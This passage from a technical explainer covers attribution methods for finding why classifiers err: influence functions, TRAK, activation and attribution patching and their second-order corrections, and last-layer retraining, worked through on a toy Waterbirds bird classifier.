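| Waterbird on land | (1.5, 0) | 2.5% | +1.26 | +39.5 |
| Landbird on water | (0, 1.5) | 2.5% | −0.46 | +37.2 |

The two columns have different scales, so only the signs and proportions within each column are worth comparing. The picture of a landbird on water is somewhat harmful in the first column and almost the most helpful in the set in the second.

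Both scores are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. A single step on a landbird on water lowers the background weight and the bias. For a waterbird on land, the lower background weight has no effect because there is no water behind the bird, and the lower bias makes the prediction worse. A refit also lowers the background weight, but this reduces the support for the many waterbirds on water, so the model raises the weight on shape to compensate, which helps the waterbird on land.

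The two rare kinds of picture also get much larger scores than the common ones, because few other pictures counteract a change that separates shape from background. So for a shortcut error, an influence function can identify the pictures where the shortcut fails, even when they have the opposite label. A plain dot product at the head counts half of these pictures as harmful.

### Projections and single concepts

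A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights. Storing one gradient for each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take at least 380 gigabytes, and the full Hessian would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. *TRAK* (2023) makes the calculation affordable by multiplying each gradient $g$ by a random matrix $P$ that reduces it to a much shorter vector. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, give the resulting score as

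$$I(z,z')\approx(P^\top g')^\top H_P^{-1}\,(P^\top g),\qquad H_P=P^\top HP .$$

With 4,096 numbers per picture, the stored gradients would take only about 79 megabytes. Randomly projecting gradients to $k$ numbers roughly preserves their dot products, with a typical error of $\|g\|\,\|g'\|/\sqrt{k}$ for two gradients $g$ and $g'$. For $k=4{,}096$, the error is about 1.6% of the product of their lengths, so the projection hides weaker relationships between individual pictures. *TRAK* reports good results for image classifiers, language models and image–text models, but states that the method depends on a linear approximation being suitable for the network.

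All these scores are based on the loss for a whole picture. Park and colleagues instead wanted to trace a single concept in image generators. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, ordinary attribution tends to return other pencil drawings, while a copyright holder would want the pictures of Pikachu. Their method replaces the usual loss with one based on how the generator's output changes when the prompt is "pencil drawing of Pikachu" instead of "pencil drawing". They report substantial improvements over earlier methods.

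We can use the same idea to find which pictures made the model rely on water, rather than which affected the loss. A step on a training picture changes the background weight by $-\eta\,r\cdot\text{background}$, which is $+0.11\eta$ for a waterbird on water and $-1.10\eta$ for a landbird on water. Each landbird on water has almost ten times the effect, but there are 19 waterbirds on water for each of them. Weighted by their shares, the upward push is 0.054 and the downward push is 0.027. Training on this set would therefore continue to strengthen the shortcut for now, which the loss-based dot products don't show.

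### How accurate are influence estimates?

To test the prediction, we can remove a training picture, retrain the model and compare the actual change in loss with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this for a handwritten digit that their model had misclassified. For logistic regression, which is a network with only a linear head, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also got useful estimates for a small convolutional network.

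Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success didn't carry over well to other networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The predicted and actual rankings of training examples had a correlation of 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. In another test, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 units to 50, and it also fell with depth. Since the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating it couldn't explain these results. Basu and colleagues point to the curvature of the loss, which grew with depth.

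Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that most of the mismatch isn't an error. They split it into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from continuing at the current weights.
- To make the Hessian invertible, people add a damping term, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of more training.
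- The influence function is a linear approximation.
- Software only solves the equation with the inverse Hessian approximately.

The first three were much larger than the last two in nearly all their networks. Bae and colleagues therefore propose comparing influence estimates with the solution to a different problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta_s)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2 .$$

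Here $\theta_s$ are the weights where training stopped, $D_i$ measures how far the model's answer on training picture $i$ has moved from its old answer, $\epsilon$ sets how strongly to remove $z$, and $\lambda$ is the damping. The goal is to make the model forget the picture $z$ while changing its other answers and its weights as little as possible.

For a ResNet-20 on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 with this alternative. For a simpler network, the correlations were −0.55 and 0.98. Each correlation is based on only 20 removed examples, so those near zero are imprecise, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

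I find the reply convincing as an account of what the number means, but it doesn't justify every use of the number. Bae and colleagues show that the alternative problem works well enough for finding mislabelled pictures. But an analyst who plans to delete pictures and retrain needs to know the effect of retraining, and the estimates of that are still poor. The linear approximation also gets much worse as she removes more examples, which is a problem for studying shortcuts, because they come from thousands of pictures together.

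The bird classifier's weights don't minimise the loss on the training set we gave it, because a larger shape weight would always reduce that loss. Its scores in the last column of the table are therefore also predictions about a local adjustment to this classifier, not about what training from scratch would produce.

Randomness in training is another difficulty. If the training set had 4,795 pictures, removing one waterbird on land should raise the loss on our misclassified bird by about $39.5/4{,}795=0.008$. Retraining a real network with the data in a different random order could easily change the loss on one picture by more than that. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) account for this randomness by defining influence through a hypothesis test. They report that their method, which needs only one training run, reliably detects planted examples that shift a language model's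 opinions.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring training sentences in language modelling really contain what the model learned from. They trained one model with sentences that had a given property, such as a type of grammatical construction or a particular fact, and one without them, to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property, and how often they did depended on the setting.

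In earlier work on facts, one method ranked supporting documents less well than a standard keyword search. In another study, supporting documents ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. However, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that influence can reflect shared internal mechanisms. In a transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks, influence separated examples that relied on different circuits.

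These figures come from language models and don't transfer to image classifiers, but the factorisation suggests why a relevant example may lack the property one is looking for. A high score requires a similar representation, and two pictures can be similar in many ways unrelated to the error. I would use an influence ranking to choose which training pictures to look at first, but I wouldn't assume that the top picture caused the error.

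### Attributing a change to particular weights

Sometimes a model makes a mistake that an earlier version didn't make. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights between the two versions. To first order,

$$\Delta L\approx\nabla_\theta L\cdot\Delta\theta=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i ,$$

and each term is one weight's share of the change in loss. A positive term means that the change to that weight made the answer worse. This has the same form as gradient times activation with a comparison picture, and it is just as independent of the activations' units, but the earlier model now provides a natural comparison point.

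In the previous section, two updates on a pair of shortcut errors changed the bird classifier's weights from $(1,\ 2)$ to about $(1.81,\ 1.05)$ and its bias from $-2$ to $-2.09$. The updates corrected both errors but increased the loss on the landbird with a waterbird-like shape, at $(2.5,\ 0)$. The attribution assigns $+1.27$ to the shape weight, 0 to the background weight and $-0.05$ to the bias. The total, 1.21, is lower than the true increase of 1.56 because the loss became steeper as the parameters changed, but the method correctly attributes the increase to the shape weight.

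People use this kind of attribution to study fine-tuning, where both the original and the fine-tuned model are available. Arora and colleagues learn their attributions instead of relying on a single gradient. They found that a small share of the weight changes from fine-tuning could account for a language model's behaviour.

The weights responsible for a behaviour are not necessarily the best ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in language models, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores hidden activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Then they edited one layer at a time to replace the fact. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work.

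Later work gives some support to both sides. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) report in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that edits were more robust when they targeted the components that look up a fact, so how one locates the fact seems to matter. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They found that well-chosen edits at random places could work as well as changing the whole model, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour comes from.

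Even in the bird classifier, which has only three adjustable numbers, the weights that an error's gradient identifies can differ from the weights that a repair changes. For the waterbird on land, the gradient for the background weight is exactly zero, so no attribution based on this gradient can assign that weight any part of the error. Yet the repair that corrected both shortcut errors cut the weight almost in half. The reason to change it comes from the landbirds on water, which a gradient computed from one waterbird can't reflect.

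### Retraining the last layer

If the representation already distinguishes the birds well, replacing the head should be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A ResNet-50 with standard training had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test pictures. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background. The networks had clearly learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight.

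Their repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the representation and discards the head:

1. Take the validation pictures, with labels for both the class and the shortcut attribute.
2. Keep every picture from the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
3. Fit a new linear head on their representations, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Repeat with ten random selections and average the heads.

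If the bird classifier were trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, it would give background a weight of exactly zero. Balancing the data makes the two rare kinds count for more, and these are the same two that got the high influence scores.

DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues list 91.4% and 88.9% for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training. Fitting the new head on training pictures worked less well than fitting it on held-out ones. This is probably because the network has memorised its training pictures, so their representations look better than those of new pictures would.

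A new head isn't always enough. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of images, with an easy digit as the shortcut and a harder image as the real evidence. When the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and the real evidence was a photograph of a car or truck, they could not recover the real evidence well from the representation. Part of the fault here lies in the earlier weights. They also used pretrained networks for Waterbirds, which probably helped preserve the birds' features.

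The table compares DFR with concept suppression, which does not change the weights. The last column gives the share of the worst group's errors that each method removed.

| Repair | Dataset | Network | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, Vitry and colleagues | Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | None | 45.9% to 63.8% | 33% |
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | Validation set | 74.9% to 92.9% | 72% |
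| Suppression, Vitry and colleagues | CelebA | ResNet-50 | None | 43.4% to 53.8% | 18% |
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | CelebA | ResNet-50 | Validation set | 46.9% to 88.3% | 78% |

Both methods gained about 18 percentage points on Waterbirds, but they had very different starting points and used different networks, so the equal gains are weak evidence of how the methods compare. CelebA is a better comparison because both teams used a ResNet-50 and started from similar accuracy. DFR gained about four times as much as the other method on that dataset.

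DFR also used much more information, since someone had to know that gender was the shortcut and label the validation pictures accordingly. It lowered average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares in training, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

As with suppression, some of DFR's gain on CelebA may just come from predicting "blond" more readily for everyone, because the balanced set contains as many blond people as dark-haired ones. Shifting the log-odds by about 2 towards "blond" in Vitry and colleagues' unmodified networks would bring accuracy to around 85% for both blond men and non-blond people overall, though it would probably be lower for non-blond women. Retraining the head on pictures balanced by hair colour alone would show how much of the rise to 88.3% depends on the gender labels.

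## When is the first-order estimate accurate?

A first-order estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays the same over the whole change, so it overstated the fall in loss from the $d=0.5$ probe on the waterbird on land, at 0.969 instead of 0.676. To predict this gap from the starting point, we can expand the loss one term further. For a change $\delta$ in the representation,

$$L(a+\delta)=L(a)+\nabla_aL\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{remainder},$$

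where $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives of this one picture's loss with respect to $a$. The new term depends on how quickly the slope changes in the direction of $\delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_aL\cdot\delta|}.$$

If this reliability ratio is small, curvature at the starting point barely alters the estimate. If it is near 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. For a gradient probe, $\delta=-dg$ with $g=\nabla_aL$, so

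$$R=\frac{d\,|g^\top Hg|}{2\,\|g\|^2},$$

and doubling the step doubles the ratio.

In the bird classifier, $H$ is $p(1-p)$ times the matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, where $p$ is the waterbird probability. For the waterbird on land, the second-order term is $+0.285$, which brings the estimate to $-0.684$. The true change is $-0.676$. The second-order term is 0.29 times the size of the first-order estimate, and the actual error of the first-order estimate is 0.30 times its size.

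### Curvature with a linear head

With a linear head, we can read both terms off the class scores. Let $\Delta o=V\delta$ be the changes in the scores. Then

$$\nabla_aL\cdot\delta=\sum_kp_k\,\Delta o_k-\Delta o_y,\qquad \delta^\top H\delta=\sum_kp_k(\Delta o_k)^2-\Big(\sum_kp_k\,\Delta o_k\Big)^2 .$$

The second expression is the variance of the score changes, weighted by the class probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never curves downwards, whatever the picture or $\delta$. With a linear head, the first-order estimate is therefore never higher than the true change in loss, so it can overstate a fall or understate a rise, but not the reverse. The same holds for changes to the head's weights, which is why the predicted rise of 1.21 in the previous section was below the true rise of 1.56.

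With two classes, a step that changes the margin by $s$ has $R=p_y|s|/2$. The ratio is low when the network is confidently wrong, because $p_y$ is small. But it measures curvature only at the starting point, and the loss may curve further along the step. Suppose a rock completely hides a waterbird on land, so $a=(0,0)$ and the margin is $-2$. The table compares the earlier probe, the replacement of this bird's activations with those of the clear waterbird on water, at $(2,1)$, and the reverse replacement.

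| Change | First-order | Second-order | True change in loss | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the waterbird on land | −0.97 | −0.68 | −0.68 | 0.29 |
| Hidden bird to clear bird | −3.52 | −2.68 | −2.00 | 0.24 |
| Clear bird to hidden bird | +0.48 | +1.32 | +2.00 | 1.76 |

The second row has the lowest ratio, yet its error is 43% of the estimate. In the third row, the estimate is far too small because of saturation. The classifier is already confident about the clear bird, so the loss is almost flat there, even though removing the bird and the water would change it a lot. Saturation of the final softmax is less of a problem when attributing errors than when explaining correct answers, because the loss is steep at wrong answers.

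First-order estimates can rank changes correctly even when the estimated sizes are wrong. With two classes, the loss always falls as the margin rises, so the estimates put different changes to the same picture in the correct order. The order may be wrong with three classes, as in the earlier example with fur and collar.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Most tests of first-order estimates on hidden activations use language models. Researchers there want to know which components produce an answer. A component may be a single neuron or an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. The standard experiment is activation patching:

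1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, and save the activations.
2. Run one of the prompts again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the other prompt.
3. Measure how much the output changes.

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention and causal tracing, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), measures the exact effect of replacing an activation. That effect can depend on the prompts and the output score, and Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on how to choose them.

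Each component needs its own run of the model, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a linear approximation,

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_aM\cdot\delta,$$

where $M$ is the output score and $\delta$ is the difference between the two saved activations. This is the directional derivative from the second section, taken towards another real input. According to Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the importance of every connection in a model.

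Zhang and Wang compared the two methods in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their $M$ is the log-probability of the correct next word, which is minus the cross-entropy loss, so errors in $M$ and in the loss are the same size. One task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary" and the second prompt swaps a name. Another requires the model to supply facts, and its second prompt replaces one word with a random word. They averaged the error of the estimates over the five components with the largest measured effects, as a share of the range of measured effects.

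### Two ways to follow the curve

The obvious correction is to add the second-order term. Differentiating the scalar $\nabla_aM\cdot\delta$ once more gives the product $H\delta$ with one extra backward pass, so we don't need to compute the full Hessian $H$. That matrix has 262,144 entries for a ResNet-18 layer with 512 activations, and far more for a whole model.

If the change is large, this correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then split $\delta$ into $K$ equal parts and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. For the hidden bird, two parts give an estimate of $-2.05$, compared with $-2.68$ for one part and a true value of $-2.00$. If the Hessian changes along the path at a rate of at most $L_3$ per unit of distance, the remaining error is at most

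$$\frac{L_3\,\|\delta\|^3}{6K^2}.$$

Integrated gradients avoid second derivatives. The method averages the gradient over points on the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$, then multiplies each activation's average by its change:

$$\text{IG}_j=\delta_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}(a+t\delta)\,dt .$$

These values add up to the true change in loss, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The results below are for the $d=0.5$ probe on the waterbird on land.

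| | Shape | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | −0.194 | −0.775 | −0.969 |
| True effect of changing one alone | −0.182 | −0.586 | −0.768 |
| Integrated gradients, both changing | −0.135 | −0.540 | −0.676 |

The true effects in the middle row don't add up to the effect of the whole probe, because each change makes the other less useful. Integrated gradients divide this reduction between the two changes. With a two-class linear head, they keep the proportions of the first-order estimate, so they correct the size of the attribution but not the fraction that goes to background.

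Zhang and Wang used a version that moves only one attention head at a time. Its estimate should converge to the head's activation-patching effect, but it is slower than measuring that effect directly. With ten points on the line, it needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas activation patching needs about 1,024 forward passes.

Their own correction needs much less computation because it calculates one product $H\delta$ for all heads at once and takes each head's part of it, but that part includes interactions with the changes in the other heads. In the bird classifier, the second-order term for changing shape alone is 0.011, while shape's part of the joint product is 0.057. The joint product is better suited to a gradient probe, which changes every activation together, than to a claim about one component.

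### How large the errors were

The table gives a selection of the errors that Zhang and Wang report, in per cent.

| Model and task | First-order | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
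| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On GPT-2 and Llama, curvature accounts for most of the first-order estimate's error, and following the curvature in five steps removes most of that error. On Pythia's name task, a single second-order correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for a second-order expansion, and the improvement with five steps supports their explanation.

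The last three rows have a further problem that curvature doesn't explain. If the remaining error shrank as $1/K^2$, five steps should have reduced Pythia's 47.5% to about 2%, but it was still 18.0%. Integrated gradients should also approach the measured effect as the number of points grows, but their error on this task was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. The two methods thus converged to about the same wrong answer. Perhaps the estimates and the reference measurement describe slightly different interventions, or numerical errors are larger than expected. Very sharp bends between the sampled points are also possible, though 35 points should have caught some of them. Until someone finds the reason, the 69% on Pythia's factual task is not good evidence of how badly a linear approximation can fail.

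In experiments, the nonlinear function of the changed unit was a poor guide to the estimate's accuracy. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the unit's local curvature and almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04. Using the local curvature as a correction, $\tfrac12f''(z)\delta^2$, produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. The bird classifier provides a little more evidence. Its probe comes after the ReLU and its head is linear, so there is no curvature where we change the activations, and the whole ratio of 0.29 comes from the final softmax.

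### The ratio as a warning

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability ratio could identify estimates that were wrong by more than 50%. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of these bad estimates. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were bad. In that model, then, estimates with a low ratio were usually accurate to within 50%, and a high ratio was mainly a reason to check the estimate with an exact measurement.

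Many false alarms should come from components with almost no first-order effect, because the ratio divides by that effect. Zhang and Wang sorted the components by the length of the change or the size of the true effect, then looked at each quarter separately. The ratio's AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest, compared with 0.70 for the full Pythia set.

Attribution patching greatly underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 head that detects repeated words. The head's measured effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but the estimate was 0.174, which ranked 27th. The ratio was 1.32, well above the threshold, but as with the clear waterbird, it understated the error, which was 3.4 times the estimate. One correction raised the estimate only to 0.404, which ranked 12th.

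The calculated bound on the remaining error can be too small, because Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each path, which gives only a lower limit on its true value. The bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B.

### Saturation and cancellation inside a network

Saturation can come from attention as well as from a nearly flat final loss. Attention uses a softmax to decide how much weight each word gets. If one word already has almost all the weight, small changes have little effect, but a large change can move the weight elsewhere. The gradient at the starting point then gives a near-zero estimate for a component that matters.

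Cancellation occurs when a component affects the answer through two routes with opposite effects. Suppose that an earlier unit $u$, which responds to long legs, raises shape and suppresses background:

$$\text{shape}=1+2u,\qquad \text{background}=\text{ReLU}(0.25-u).$$

At $u=0$ the margin is $-0.5$. Raising $u$ slightly adds $2u$ to the margin through shape and removes $2u$ through background, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is zero. Once $u$ passes 0.25, background is off and can't fall further. At $u=0.75$ the margin is $+0.5$ and the classifier labels the waterbird correctly. The loss has fallen by 0.5, but the first-order estimate and the second-order term are both zero, so $R$ is zero divided by zero.

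Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways attribution patching fails that make important components look unimportant. Their improved method, AtP\*, treats the softmax in attention separately and drops parts of the gradient during backpropagation. They recommend using the gradient estimate as a filter before activation patching, and they provide a bound on the probability that the filter has missed something. This is a sensible use of an estimate that takes little compute, but the filter will still discard components whose effects it wrongly estimates to be near zero.

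Zhang and Wang found no official implementation of AtP\*, so they wrote their own. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. This is not strong evidence for ranking the methods, because Zhang and Wang developed one and wrote the code for the other. The result does fit the finding that much of the curvature lies downstream of the component. The attention part of AtP\* doesn't apply to an image classifier without attention, but such a classifier can still have units with opposing effects.

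### Kinks in ReLU networks

The models that Zhang and Wang tested use smooth relatives of ReLU, which bend gradually. ReLU itself is two straight pieces joined at a kink. In a standard ResNet with fixed weights, the class scores are therefore linear functions of the hidden activations until some unit switches on or off. Write $J$ for the derivatives of the scores with respect to $a$ and $p$ for the vector of class probabilities. Between kinks,

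$$H=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J .$$

All the curvature comes from the final softmax, and $H$ contains no information about how close the nearest kink is. The error bound doesn't apply across a kink, because it requires second derivatives to exist along the whole path.

For the landbird with a waterbird-like shape, at $(2.5,\ 0)$, a probe with $d=0.5$ has a predicted fall in loss of 0.969 and a ratio of 0.29, the same as for the waterbird on land. But once we set the negative background activation back to zero, as before, the loss falls by only 0.182. The error is 81% of the estimate, even though the estimate would have met a threshold of 0.3 on the ratio.

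In a ReLU network, an analyst should therefore rerun the head at several points along the change and look for a sudden shift in slope. Counting how many later units switch on or off also helps. If none do, the second-order term correctly describes the curvature at the starting point, and only the softmax can cause an error. If many do, the gradient and Hessian at the starting point can't be relied on to predict the output at the end of the change. Smooth activation functions don't entirely remove the problem, because they can bend sharply enough to act like a kink over a long step.

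### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Measuring a few effects exactly reveals the errors in their estimates, and those errors may help correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use this idea in Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On a single prompt, they measure a small sample of components with both small and large estimated effects. They add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component, and use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

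The correction helps if most of the errors have the same sign. Convexity guarantees this for the loss of a classifier with a linear head. Zhang and colleagues found it empirically for the difference between two word scores in deep networks, where nothing guarantees it. They made 256 measurements in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The correction made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates.

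The median error used for the correction has to come from a representative sample of components. When it came from the components with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the error on two of Gemma's three tasks. Those components have unusual errors, so their median was the wrong adjustment for the other components.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct that component's average effect over new ones. On factual prompts, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the name task, the same correction raised Qwen2.5's error by 52%. The exact measurements had again been made where the estimates were largest, and Zhang and colleagues consider the failure consistent with that selection.

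The idea is promising but untested for image classifiers. To estimate the average effects of concepts on all waterbirds that a network misclassifies as landbirds, one could measure the effects exactly on a random sample of them. The first-order estimate's errors might be similar within this group, but the group includes both the bird in the reeds and the bird on bamboo, so one would want to check different kinds of picture separately.

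### Two robot models with opposite results

The accuracy of a first-order estimate can differ greatly between models that do the same job. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the text. They applied attribution patching to 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks and checked selected layers with activation patching.

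The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for $\pi_{0.5}$, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for four layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ were between 0.0002 and 0.0013. The measured effects were between about $-0.05$ and $-0.35$, so they had the opposite sign and were at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the failure wasn't confined to them.

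Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the later layers, which would explain why early layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ had some of the largest discrepancies. But the estimate worked in GR00T's action module, which has 32 layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the discrepancies. The models also differ in how language reaches the action module, and two models aren't enough to isolate the reason. The correlation of 0.946 for GR00T also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because they could all be too small by the same factor.

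### Learning an attribution instead of differentiating once

Arora and colleagues train their attribution scores instead of relying on a single gradient. At each training step, their method picks a random number $k$, mostly preserves the $k$ components with the highest scores, and shifts the others towards their activations on a second input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the preserved components are enough to produce the original answer. The first gradient equals gradient times difference at a partly altered input, apart from a constant shift in the scores. In expectation, one training step gives a form of integrated gradients. Further training can therefore correct errors in the first gradient's estimate.

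On the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses a hidden test set, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps a growing share of the model's components, replaces the rest, and compares the resulting gap between the right and wrong answers' scores with the full model's gap. The lead is hard to interpret because a set of components that reproduced the full model perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the chosen components exaggerate the gap, often because the method has left out components that reduce it.

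Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this gap has no upper limit and that large sets dominate the score. They add a measure, compactness, that counts how often small sets still favour the right answer. Their method scored higher than integrated gradients on compactness for some kinds of component and slightly lower for others. This is a much smaller advantage, but doing well on both measures is still a good result.

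They also compared the rankings the methods produced. The weaker gradient methods agreed with their method about attention heads but disagreed about MLP blocks. Methods that performed well, including direct interventions, agreed with it more closely. A gradient can therefore be adequate for one kind of component and poor for another in the same model.

The training uses a whole dataset and produces one ranking, so it can't explain why a particular waterbird was misclassified as a landbird. It could be useful for a group of similar errors if the loss rewarded the correct label.

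### Checking a gradient probe on an image classifier

Attribution patching exists because language models have many components and take a lot of compute to run. This reason mostly doesn't apply to an image classifier with a late cut. Running a linear head takes one matrix multiplication, so an analyst can measure the exact effect of each of 170 concept directions and use the gradient only to choose the direction of a probe. Even with an earlier cut, testing 170 concepts on 50 misclassified pictures takes 8,500 runs of the rest of the network, which is a modest calculation. The first-order estimate remains useful for scanning thousands of separate units or millions of weights. Estimates for weights are much harder to check if checking requires retraining, as the poor match between influence functions and retraining showed.

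The error percentages from language models don't apply to gradient probes. In patching, another real input determines both the direction and the length of $\delta$. A probe follows the loss gradient for a distance that the analyst chooses, possibly to a representation that no picture could produce. However, the analyst can use patching on a classifier too. For the waterbird on land, the earlier comparison with a bird on water gave a first-order estimate of 1.245 for the missing background. Inserting that bird's background value and rerunning the head lowers the loss by 0.773. This drop is exact for this head and that replacement, and it doesn't depend on a step size.

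A probe's step size $d$ is hard to interpret without the size of the resulting shift. The $d=0.5$ probe moves the representation of the waterbird on land by 0.70, nearly half its original length, whereas the same $d$ would barely move the representation of a picture with a tiny gradient. The step of 20,000 that Vitry and colleagues chose would give a ratio of about 11,750 for this bird, but only about 12 with the batch averaging considered earlier.

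Raw shift lengths are also not comparable between networks. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the typical shift was 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2, yet the error bound held more often in Gemma, where the curvature changed more slowly. It is more useful to compare a shift with the typical distance between two pictures of the same class at the chosen layer. A shift much longer than that has left the region we can learn about from the network's behaviour on real pictures, even if the head still returns the right label.

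## What shows that an attributed concept caused the errors?

Suppose an analyst reports that missing water explains a set of mistakes. Even if she has measured the effect of the water direction exactly, she may be making any of three claims:

1. Sensitivity: a small move along the water direction changes the loss.
2. Effect: a larger move along it, of a size that the layer allows, changes the classifier's answer.
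3. Cause: the classifier got these pictures wrong because they lacked water, and would have got them right if they had shown water and been otherwise the same.

Sensitivity to a concept doesn't guarantee that changing the concept will correct an error. The landbird with a waterbird-like shape, at $(2.5,\ 0)$, has a loss gradient of 1.24 for background. But its background activation is already zero and can't fall further, so changing that activation won't correct the answer.

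Changing a concept can have an effect on an error that the concept didn't cause. Raising background above 1 corrects the classification of the waterbird in the reeds, but a lack of water can't have caused that error, because the bird is on a pond. The concept's name can also be wrong. If the "water" direction responds to blue tones, both sensitivity and effect can hold even though water has nothing to do with the mistake.

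### Matching tests to claims

| Test | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights and repeat the attribution | The attribution depends on what the network learned | Whether the attribution is right |
| Remove the direction and compare with random ones | Effect | What the direction represents |
| Change the property in the picture itself | Cause | Which internal direction carries the property |
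| Plant a shortcut and see whether the method finds it | The method can find shortcuts of that kind | Whether its other findings are right |

The randomisation test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, the test showed that a then popular class of pixel heatmaps didn't depend on whether the network had been trained. Among the concept methods, TCAR would fail if we randomised only the head, because it never uses the head. A gradient probe with a linear head passes automatically because a new head gives a new gradient, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

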